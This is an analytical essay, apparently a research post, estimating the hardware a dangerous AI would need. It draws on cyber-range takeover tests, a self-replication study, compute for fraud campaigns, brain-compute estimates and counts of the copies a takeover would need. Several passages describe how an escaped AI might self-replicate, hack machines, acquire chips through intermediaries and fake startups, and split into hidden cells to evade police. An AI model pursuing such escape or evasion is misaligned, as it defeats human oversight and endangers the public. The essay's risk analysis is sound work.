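Defenders can repair a flaw without building an attack, so small models may already be quite useful to them. An AI trying to take over machines needs an attack that works, but not always a new one, because many organizations leave known flaws unrepaired or protect important systems with weak passwords. The ability to combine ordinary attacks into a long campaign may therefore matter more than the ability to discover flaws.

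### Carrying out a whole attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for dangerous capabilities with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

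This test is much more complete than the tests of small models on Mythos's flaws. The model has to choose its own next step, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes. But the network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI can't say how the model would do against a well-defended one. An escaped AI would presumably face defenders eventually, so a simulation without them makes its task look easier than it would be.

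Long attacks also require a model to read and write a lot of text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still making progress near that limit. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 has a theoretical maximum speed of 74 tokens a second, so writing 100 million would take about 16 days. Most of the tokens are probably text the model reads, which is much faster than writing, but a gaming PC would still be slow at a job like this even if the model were capable of it.

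In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The estimate is based on two of the leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

This range understates V4-Pro's lag. On 70 short tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best model of its time at hacking. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep pursuing a long plan. Only the second explanation would suggest that open-weight models are worse at long tasks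 in general. In a wider assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities near those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a similar lag.

AISI's estimate also compares the open-weight models with closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a big jump in the spring. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match that jump.

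Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights to follow by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models, but it did finish the 32-step attack, just over three months after Mythos Preview first did. TechInformed reports that K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its average is close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which agrees with AISI's estimate of the lag. Finishing the attack shows that a model can occasionally do much better than its average, and an attacker who can try many times may need only one success.

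None of these models would run on a gaming PC at a useful speed. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are far too large, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Forkast, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, which would just fit on a server with eight B200 chips or would need 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each.

The formula for shrinking models gives a rough estimate of when home computers might catch up. Kimi K3 would have to become 44 times smaller to fit on one of those cards, which would take 1.6 years if models shrink 10x a year and 3.4 years if they shrink 3x. A model running on a 32 GB card might then match Kimi K3's hacking ability between early 2028 and late 2029. However, these rates come from exams, and nobody has shown that the model size needed to carry out a long attack shrinks as fast as the size needed to answer science questions.

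Less ambitious attacks need less hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a Palisade Research study, found that a 27-billion-parameter model on one data-center chip copied itself to deliberately vulnerable test machines in 33% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse.

### Fraud, propaganda and biology

Besides hacking, an AI could use fraud and disinformation to get money or cause harm. Puri estimated how much hardware someone would need to run such campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. He started from real cases, such as automated disinformation before the Brexit referendum and a scam that cost a company millions of dollars, and divided each into the texts, images and voice recordings it required. Then he measured how much computing each item took on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, and repeated the calculation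 many times, varying assumptions such as message length and image quality.

Ten V100 GPUs, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign Puri studied, even at his upper estimates. He also found that ordinary work such as transcribing calls or predicting the shapes of proteins takes more computing than any of the campaigns. A hardware limit strict enough to prevent the fraud would therefore hinder many businesses and laboratories.

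But Puri measured what the campaigns would need without testing whether they would succeed, since nobody received the simulated messages. He admits that models of this size may not yet be good enough, though he expects that they soon will be. He cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, but changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting a company's accountant to transfer a million dollars. Puri's figures suggest that computing power wouldn't be the main obstacle for an escaped AI that lived by fraud. It would have more trouble getting bank accounts and keeping them open.

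Hong and colleagues ran a rare test of whether AI help leads to better results in biology, a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory work. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the AI could have nearly doubled the novices' chances without the trial detecting it.

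The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't settle how much the frontier models of late 2026 would help. It is somewhat more informative about small models. Based on the consumer lag, the best models that run on a gaming card should now do about as well on exams as the leading models of mid-2025 did. If those leading models gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory, today's small models probably don't either, especially since they store fewer facts. People with no laboratory experience are the easiest case to measure but not the most worrying, since an expert might get more out of the same model. Harm that a person does with an AI's advice is also different from a takeover by the AI.

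The table lists the smallest model that has shown each capability in these tests. Smaller models may also have some of these capabilities, because researchers mostly run the longest and most expensive tests on the leading models.

| Capability | Smallest model shown to have it | Hardware for one copy | How complete the test was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file | GPT-OSS-20b, 20 billion parameters | One gaming card | No specific hints, but someone chose the file; no attack |
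| Explaining the OpenBSD flaw | GPT-OSS-120b, 120 billion parameters | One 80 GB data-center chip | One function, with a hint; no attack |
| Finding new flaws in a whole operating system core | GPT-5.4-nano, size unpublished | Unknown | Whole search, but a person with AI help sorted real flaws from false alarms |
| Regularly building working attacks on Firefox flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, size unpublished | Unknown, perhaps a full rack | Working attacks, but on flaws already found |
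| Completing the 32-step network attack | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | One server with eight B200 chips | Whole attack from inside the network, with no defenders |
| Copying itself to other machines | A 27-billion-parameter model | One data-center chip | Whole process, on deliberately vulnerable machines |
| Producing material for fraud and disinformation | Models under 30 billion parameters, by assumption | At most ten V100 chips for a whole campaign | Computing needs only; no victims and no measure of success |
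| Helping novices with laboratory biology | None | Not applicable | Practical work by people, with models from mid-2025 |

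## Estimating the least hardware a human-level AI could need

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes tries to estimate from the human brain how small a human-level AI could eventually become. His 75% chance that a single gaming PC would be enough comes from that calculation. Tests of existing models only show what small models can do now, and the shrinkage rates only suggest how that may change over a few years.

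### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain uses about 20 watts and can do everything a human-level AI would have to do. If a computer can carry out the same processing, then one with as much processing power as a brain, running the right software, is enough for human-level AI. A better design might need less, so this comparison can give only an upper limit on the minimum hardware required.

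Comparing a brain with a graphics card requires an estimate of the brain's computing power in operations per second, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The method he trusts most multiplies the number of signals passing between brain cells each second by the number of operations needed to reproduce each signal's effect. It gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another method estimates the computing power needed to match a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a maximum.

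Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists disagree on the answer, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. He also assumes the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use. Bandwidth usually limits how fast a single copy of a model runs, so we can't tell from his range which real computer would be enough.

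### Byrnes's calculation

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's preferred method:

*operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal*

Synapses are the connections through which brain cells signal one another. Byrnes chooses the low end of Carlsmith's range for two of the three factors.

| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
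| Operations per signal | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

He drops the higher synapse count because it seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and a calculation that rounds up too much. He chooses one operation per signal because, on one plausible account, part of what a synapse does amounts to "just some ANDs and ORs", which might take even less than one operation.

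Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ as a very generous upper bound because it is the computation needed to imitate the brain signal by signal. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He thinks programmers who understood the brain's method could reduce the computation by a factor of perhaps 100 by writing the method directly for a chip, though he admits that he offers no justification for that number. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. Imitating it perfectly in real time was difficult even on a 3 GHz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but less faithful imitations ran the same games well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

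The example shows that exact imitation is wasteful. But even the less demanding imitations needed a processor eight times as fast as the console's, so the example doesn't show that a rewritten brain would need less computing than the original.

The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is nearly 10¹⁴. This is the main basis for the 75% probability he gives to running the AI at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient. They don't cover training the AI.

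Allowing ten more years of progress in chips and letting the AI run five times more slowly raises Byrnes's probability by only 10 percentage points. So most of his doubt comes from the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, in which case neither allowance would help much.

### How much a brain remembers

An AI also needs enough memory, and here Byrnes's argument is less secure. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information, using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as a yardstick:

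1. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he guesses would compress to about 100 GB.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 knows about 100 times as much as any person about the things it covers, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person's share would then take up 1 GB.
3. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would store at most about 10 GB.

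As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB, and if anything that rate seems too high to him. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 GB a second, so it could read all 10 GB 100 times a second.

This leaves only a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex must learn to detect edges separately for each small part of the field of view, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

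A commenter on the post objected that the calculation is circular, because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything a person needs for human-level language. Byrnes replied that people's advantage over such models is their ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thinks has little to do with how much they have stored. He may be right, but this remains a guess because nobody has yet built a small model with that ability.

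In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections, the first about people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, a savant, had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that this would take about 3 GB if the brain stored the text efficiently, and perhaps much more if it didn't, since Peek could also memorize phone books. He now prefers to say that a brain stores at most about 100 GB.

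The second correction is that he had confused the information a brain uses with the space it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

Byrnes kept both probabilities. He says he had already allowed for errors of this size and that 100 GB is an upper bound. He guesses that keeping track of unlikely ideas matters less than 1% of the time and that researchers would find ways around a shortage of memory bandwidth.

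This defense is only partly convincing. An AI that needed the full 100 GB wouldn't fit in an RTX 4090's 24 GB. The PC could keep the rest in its much slower ordinary memory, which might be good enough if Byrnes is right that most memories go unused until something triggers them. Otherwise the AI would need five such cards or two 80 GB data-center chips. The space for learning is a bigger problem, because Byrnes considers it critical that a real human-level AI keeps learning while it works, and even ideas that rarely matter take up space.

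The corrections therefore weaken the claim about a single graphics card more than the broader conclusion, since five cards also count as dispersed hardware. The broader conclusion would be weaker if an AI had to store something for every synapse. A computer engineer who commented on the post multiplied 68 billion brain cells by 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection, and got 68 TB, which he calculated would take 960 Nvidia A100 chips and cost perhaps $50 million. Byrnes lists this possibility among his main doubts, but points out that existing models handle language, speech, images and robot movement with at most a hundredth of the memory.

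### Whether a graphics card can run a brain efficiently

Jacob Cannell, who has written several essays on brains and AI hardware, thinks Byrnes has overlooked how graphics cards work. In a comment on the post, he accepts 10¹⁴ signals a second as a reasonable estimate for the brain, but he argues that a graphics card can't process those signals at close to its advertised speed, for two reasons.

The first is that a graphics card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's wiring is *sparse*, meaning each cell connects to only a few of the others. A full grid of these connections would be mostly zeros, and the card would multiply those too. Cannell estimates that the grid would have at least 10¹⁵ entries, ten times the number of synapses. Updating all of them 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

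The second reason is bandwidth. A single brain-like AI has one stream of thought, so the card can't save bandwidth by handling many conversations at once, and it must read about one byte for every operation. That would require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s or about 30 H100s (four eight-chip servers).

Cannell thinks compressing the brain's contents to 10 GB wouldn't help, because compact storage makes each calculation take more compute. In his view, the brain uses a large, sparse circuit that takes little compute to run, while language models use a compact one in which every parameter takes part in every step.

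Byrnes replies that if that is right, the brain should get far more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He counts about 3 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3 to process a token and learn from it. A 0.3-second thought in the tenth of the cortex that does similar work takes about 3 × 10¹² operations at his upper bound, which would make GPT-3 ten times as efficient as the brain. Cannell gets roughly equal figures for the two, and adds that the brain learns language from several hundred times less text. The brain may therefore need its large circuit to learn quickly.

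Neither Cannell nor Byrnes can settle this by counting operations, because nobody knows whether processing one token is equivalent to a third of a second of thought. They mainly disagree about how closely an AI would have to follow the brain's layout. Cannell's figures are a fair estimate of the hardware needed to copy the brain's sparse wiring onto today's cards. Byrnes expects programmers to find a different layout that suits the cards, as they already have for some of what the brain does with language and images. Whether they could do the same for scientific invention is unknown.

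### Higher and lower guesses

In early 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus was that five years after someone first demonstrated an AI matching humans, such an AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He suspects the forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms, so that only more computing could close the gap between the AI of 2023 and human ability.

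The table converts the estimates into hardware, counting six RTX 4090s as one H100. It covers only arithmetic, so memory or bandwidth needs could raise the requirement.

| Operations per second | Source | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | About 1 | Less than 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 12 | 2 |
| 10¹⁷ | Cannell's estimate for sparse wiring, and the top of Carlsmith's main range | 1,200 | 200 |
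| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median | 3,600 | 600 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that more is needed | 12 million | 2 million |

Even the Metaculus figure is only 75 eight-chip servers, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. This hardware would be far too expensive for a hobbyist, but it is tiny compared with a frontier data center. Of these figures, only the last would clearly require a giant site, since 2 million H100s are about a sixth of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. But Carlsmith leaves a good deal of probability between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹, so a large requirement remains plausible.

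Eliezer Yudkowsky's guesses are far lower. He has said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level, human-speed intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also guesses that human programmers might eventually manage it on a 1995 home computer, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

The 286 can address only 16 MB of memory. Byrnes suspects that this is too little for the knowledge a person relies on, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge when needed. He also mentions the objection that even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed would exceed the chip's speed. The 1995 computer is harder to rule out, but Byrnes doesn't think it matters for policy whether that computer would be enough. If an RTX 4090 is enough, human-level AI will be abundant and very hard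 to govern.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason in 2018 to take low estimates seriously. A program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person, though people once thought chess demanded the full power of the human mind. Byrnes checked the comparison and found it plausible. He estimates that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that an AI designed for science would be better at it than people even if it were only as smart as a crow.

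Chess is a favorable example, though, because it has fixed rules and a small board, and a program can learn it by playing against itself millions of times. A scientist has to know a great deal about the world and often has to wait for experiments. So the chess result is a good reason not to assume that human-level science needs a brain-sized computer, but it is little help in estimating how much smaller the computer could be.

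### Why this says little about today's language models

Byrnes is confident that an AI at von Neumann's level requires important new ideas, and his 75% estimate concerns what would be possible some years after people had found them. It is not a forecast that the models on people's gaming PCs will soon reach that level. Nor is it evidence that a language model with von Neumann's ability would fit in 24 GB, or even that such a model could exist. Shapira, introducing an interview with Byrnes in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, says Byrnes thinks language models will plateau before they become truly dangerous.

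Two years later, Byrnes (2025) restated this view more strongly in *Foom & Doom 1*, which argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is again the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to fit in a rather small genome. Without modification, that design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had been useful on the African savannah. Since nobody understands how the cortex works, he concludes that researchers have yet to discover a powerful learning method. He tentatively guesses that finding it will probably take 5 to 25 years. Once they have it, he expects one gaming card to be enough even for training.

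A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that most of the gains in language models come from making them larger and training them for longer. The commenter points out that researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and that these match it without substantially exceeding it. Another commenter replies that the alternatives may share a limit because they share a general approach, so a different approach could still do better.

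In a longer reply to the essay, a commenter accepts that a better method may exist but doubts that it would be efficient at first. The commenter thinks early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human uses in a lifetime of learning, and that closing that gap would take a lot of research. The commenter adds that modern language models also have a simple core that someone could explain in 30 pages, yet developers needed many years to get this far. This argument is compatible with Byrnes's figure for the eventual minimum, but it casts doubt on how soon anyone would reach it.

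Byrnes says the most likely reason his estimate would be badly wrong is that researchers never find some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, and use brute force instead. Human-level AI would then exist, but only on much larger machines.

Progress since mid-2025 counts somewhat against his view of language models. They now speed up research at Anthropic and can solve open problems in physics, and they have not clearly plateaued. Their poor judgment in Anthropic's biology tests is what he would expect, but further training might fix it. None of this tests the claim about a gaming PC, because nobody has built the kind of AI the claim is about.

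If scale is what matters, the rates at which language models shrink are a better guide than the brain to the least hardware a dangerous AI could need. But Byrnes argues in a July 2026 note that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent that it is real, comes from features that a brain-like AI wouldn't share. If he is right, those rates don't apply to brain-like AI, and the hardware needed could fall suddenly, at a date nobody can predict from past trends.

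### Training a brain-like AI

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need about a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that went into GPT-4. An RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do that much computing, well beyond the "many months" he suggests for a single card. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which could finish in about six weeks, again counting each H100 as six RTX 4090s.

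Byrnes expects training to take little compute because of a comparison between learning and working. Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites Karnofsky's estimate that the hardware used to train a model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The AI ratio is more than ten million times the human one, and Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

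The difference arises partly because Karnofsky's figure is a projection. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Running it for a year at three tokens a second, about the pace of speech, takes 3.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so training took roughly 9,000 times as many. The ratio can be far lower when measured in chip time instead of operations. Training Mistral Large 4 took as much chip time as one eight-GPU server provides in 83 years. This ratio is so low because a copy running alone leaves most of its chips' computing power idle.

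Byrnes also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that a network the size of the brain should learn for millions of years, by the rules developers use for language models, but people die long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference, because he thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than the argument requires.

The ratio determines who could train such an AI. If one gaming PC can run it and the ratio is 20, then 240 PCs could train it in a month, assuming they can share the work efficiently. If the ratio is instead 300 million, training it would take more than four years on all the AI chips the world had in late 2025.

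Byrnes doubts that this matters much in practice. He expects the trained weights to end up on the dark web eventually, and modifying an existing AI takes much less computing than training a new one. A commenter objects that restrictions on training would still delay such an AI until people could train one covertly, which might take a long time. This objection is reasonable until someone trains such an AI, because there are no weights to leak before then.

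## Counting the copies a takeover would need

Suppose Byrnes is right that one gaming PC could run an AI as capable as John von Neumann. Von Neumann advised the US government but never came close to taking it over. An AI of his ability would probably need many copies of itself, much faster thinking or a way to keep growing, and all of these take hardware. A takeover could therefore require a great deal of computing power even if each copy runs on a single PC.

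### Several hundred million workers

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes that AIs could win by numbers depends on how much more computing a model takes to train than to run. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level AI and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

*copies the training hardware could run for a year = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million*

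That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and use it to rent more computers. They could also research ways to fit more copies onto each computer, so there might soon be billions of them.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. With Cannell's estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for brain-like wiring, the same hardware would run only 300,000 copies.

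Karnofsky's population of AI copies couldn't hide on home computers. Each copy needs slightly more arithmetic than one RTX 4090 can do, so the population would need over 300 million of these cards. A generous guess is that 20 million gaming cards have as much memory as a 4090. On data-center chips, the population would need about 60 million H100s. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

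Companies are building toward such numbers anyway. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the supply of memory chips to estimate how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Since the agents wouldn't stop at night or on weekends, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents. These figures don't account for the quality of the work.

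Such agents would start out in large data centers, so they would still need the safe headquarters that Karnofsky describes.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run few human-level AIs and use most computers for other things. A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human helpers and rent more machines through them. To outsiders, this might look like a few people renting servers for a trading business. The AI would need little hardware at first, but it would still have to grow, and most of the machines for rent are in data centers.

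### Whether an AI needs a civilization

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a dangerous AI would need a large population. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that people needed a civilization to take over the planet because each person is so limited, and that one AI could be far more capable than one person.

If a takeover does require many copies, they will come quickly, according to the page. Raising and educating a person takes decades, while a company can copy a trained model in minutes. So once AIs are capable enough that a million copies could take over, it probably won't be long before a million are running. According to a guess in a note on the page, about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, comparable to the population of a small nation.

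There is no agreed way to count copies, though. Two months later, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The researcher Tom Davidson had earlier forecast 3 million copies of GPT-5, a figure quoted in *Counting AGIs*. The estimates differ partly because one loaded model can hold many conversations at once, and it isn't clear how many conversations count as one worker.

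A company with a data center full of chips could copy an AI quickly, which is a good reason not to expect a long wait between the first dangerous AI and a large population of them. But an AI on dispersed hardware would have to find each new machine, get into it and keep people from noticing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out on their site that an AI could use existing infrastructure. It could take control of factories, or have laboratories make DNA for it, until it had something better. A takeover would then need fewer copies, because human workers would keep running the power plants as long as they didn't realize they were helping the AI.

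### Work that copies can share

How far numbers can make up for ability depends on the job. Searching a million files for software flaws divides well, because each copy can take a share. So does fraud, since thousands of copies can write to thousands of victims. But some steps have to wait for others. If a share *s* of a job can't be divided, the most that *n* copies can speed it up is:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)*

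If 5% of a plan has to happen in order, a thousand copies can finish it 19.6 times faster than one copy, and a million copies just under 20 times faster.

Experiments are often the part of a project that can't be divided among copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this point about AI research, where a chip running a copy of an AI researcher can't also run an experiment. If experiments are what limits progress, a company should run no copies unless they have better ideas than its best human researcher. An AI developing a pathogen in one hidden laboratory would have a similar problem, because even ten thousand copies would have to wait for the same cultures to grow.

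Copies of one model also share its blind spots. If the model can't detect that one of its human helpers is an undercover police officer, using a thousand copies probably won't help much. Giving them different instructions adds some variety, but less than a thousand different people would have. Even different people can't always make up for a lack of ability by voting. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet, although it was a difficult game for him.

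Faster thinking helps with steps that have to happen in order, unless they depend on something physical. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027 (the scenario with Agent-2), predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. This would take 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips specialized for inference.

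Gaming PCs are much slower. Epoch AI uses a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. A 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 can generate tokens at most about 9 times that fast. Adding PCs lets the AI run more copies but doesn't make any of them faster.

An AI that relies on numbers therefore needs a plan that it can divide among its copies.

### How far an escaped population could grow

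METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication found no decisive barrier to large numbers of AI agents operating outside human control, but METR's researchers disagreed on whether the agents would run on more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 0.07% of the world's total in January 2026.

The case for growth beyond that point is that chips are easy to get. Many companies rent out servers with hardly any identity checks. An AI with money could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops or set up fake startups that order data-center chips. It could put the machines in ordinary offices, where a small group of chips wouldn't use enough power to attract attention. If it split itself into hundreds of separate cells, the police could find one without finding the others. Hacker networks and insurgent groups that work this way have been very hard to eliminate.

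A larger population of escaped agents, however, does more that people can notice. Stopping every online crime is hard, but it is easier to stop criminals from buying chips with the proceeds, and governments that were frightened enough could tighten the rules for selling chips. The agents would also compete for honest work with companies that had more chips and newer models. They might last for years without ever getting more than a tiny share of the world's hardware.

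METR gave the scenario low priority, with good reason. Agents that can survive on 10,000 chips would probably need further abilities, or far more resources, before they could do catastrophic damage. AIs that never escape may be the bigger worry, because their developers might give them, with few controls, much more hardware than the AIs could steal.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents can run more agents now than in 2024, though, because newer chips have improved faster at running agents than at raw computing. Jason Li of Epoch AI finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The same number of H100-equivalents could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

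### 10,000 chips against 100,000 gaming PCs

Two hypothetical AIs illustrate what populations of this size could do. One has 10,000 H100s, and the other has 100,000 gaming PCs, each with an RTX 4090. Each agent keeps 30,000 tokens in its working memory, which takes about 10 GB if it uses as much memory per token as Llama-3.1-70B.

The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That leaves room for one agent on a gaming card and six on an H100.

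Mistral Large 4 needs 590 GB of memory, so each AI has to split the model across several machines. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, which leaves room for 70 agents. Thirty gaming cards have 720 GB, which leaves room for 13. If a message between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes 1.5 seconds to pass through all thirty cards.

| Hardware | Model | Agents at once | Most tokens per second for each agent |
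|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 27 billion parameters | 60,000 | 46 |
| 100,000 gaming PCs | 27 billion parameters | 100,000 | 43 |
| 10,000 H100s | Mistral Large 4 | 44,000 | 42 |
| 100,000 gaming PCs | Mistral Large 4 | 43,000 | 0.7 |

With the small model, the gaming PCs run more agents than the H100s at nearly the same speed. With the large one, they run about as many agents, but roughly 60 times more slowly. The PCs are also unreliable. If each is off 10% of the time, all thirty in a group are on at once only 4% of the time, so the AI would need many spares. Recent models often use less working memory than Llama did, which would raise all four agent counts.

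Newer data-center chips can run many more agents at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which each GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the older H200 ran 1.4. The benchmark counts only agents that run at or above a set speed, and NVIDIA gives results for minimums of 20 and 60 tokens a second. At the reported rates, 10,000 GB300s could run 575,000 agents, and 10,000 H200s could run 14,000.

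This 41-fold difference may be unusually large. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about Epoch AI's estimates, puts the GB300's advantage at eightfold for agents with much longer texts. It adds that a GB300 running Kimi K3 reached about half the speed Epoch AI had calculated. If each GB300 had eight times the H200's measured result, 10,000 of them would run 112,000 agents.

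Comparing agents with human workers is harder. Real systems run well below their theoretical speed, so this comparison assumes that each agent on a gaming PC writes 15 tokens a second, or 1.3 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so each agent would match about five people. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the 100,000 PCs together would do the work of 16,000 to 160,000 people, and only on tasks that the small model can do.

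Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI gives a similar number for data-center chips. It assumes that 480,000 H100-equivalents could support 7 million workers, or about 15 per chip, so 10,000 chips would support around 150,000 workers. The range for 10,000 chips is about 8,000 to 6 million workers.

A hidden workforce of 100,000 could commit a lot of fraud or search a lot of software for flaws. But it is about three thousand times smaller than the population in Karnofsky's argument, so it would need other advantages to overpower anyone.

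### Defenders with bigger computers

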